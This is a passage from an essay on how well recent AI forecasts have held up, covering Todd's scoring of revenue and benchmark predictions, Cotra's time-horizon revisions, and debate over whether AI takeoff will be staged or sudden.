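Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and the general public did worst. AI experts did better, but all three groups underestimated AI progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of the year, but it reached 94% by September.

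This is a good reason to distrust someone who expects progress to slow merely because the alternative sounds extreme. It is much weaker evidence about whether change will be sudden, because a score that was forecast to reach 32% can reach 94% through a dozen ordinary releases. Someone who predicted a sudden leap to superhuman mathematics in 2026 would have been closer than Todd on the score, but could still have been wrong about how it happened.

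Todd's results don't settle which long-range forecasts are right either. We can already check predictions about revenue and benchmark scores, but not yet those about the full automation of work. By Christiano's economic definition, takeoff hasn't started, so nobody has a track record of predicting its speed.

Some forecasts have erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Yet they estimated in November that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. If both findings are right, they overestimated how quickly models would improve but underestimated how much a given model would speed up research.

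Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Clark reports that she came to think 100 hours was a reasonable expectation. In November, METR estimated up to 27 hours for public models. It used a harder set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but so far her original forecast looks better than the correction.

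### Who still expects one decisive step?

These short-timeline forecasts all begin with models that people already use. Companies use those models to build better ones, and later models do more of the work. The forecasts differ over how quickly this happens and whether it runs into a shortage of computing power, but none depends on a first version going straight to superintelligence. Mowshowitz says recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, although it is still useful to speak of a time when it has clearly begun.

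In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes still expects something much closer to the old picture, because he takes the human brain as proof that a simple, efficient design remains to be discovered. Ben Goertzel has similar hopes for his own system, OpenCog Hyperon. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a very fast takeoff is fairly likely, since AI might cross a critical threshold, but they don't say which change would push it across.

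The November evidence is barely relevant to Byrnes's view because it comes from language models trained at enormous expense. If a much simpler and more efficient design exists, steady progress at Anthropic doesn't show how hard it would be to find. But fast staged development could help someone find it sooner. A company with millions of automated researchers could search for new designs while improving its existing models. The decisive system might then be the first of its kind, but people would have needed a long series of ordinary models to reach it.
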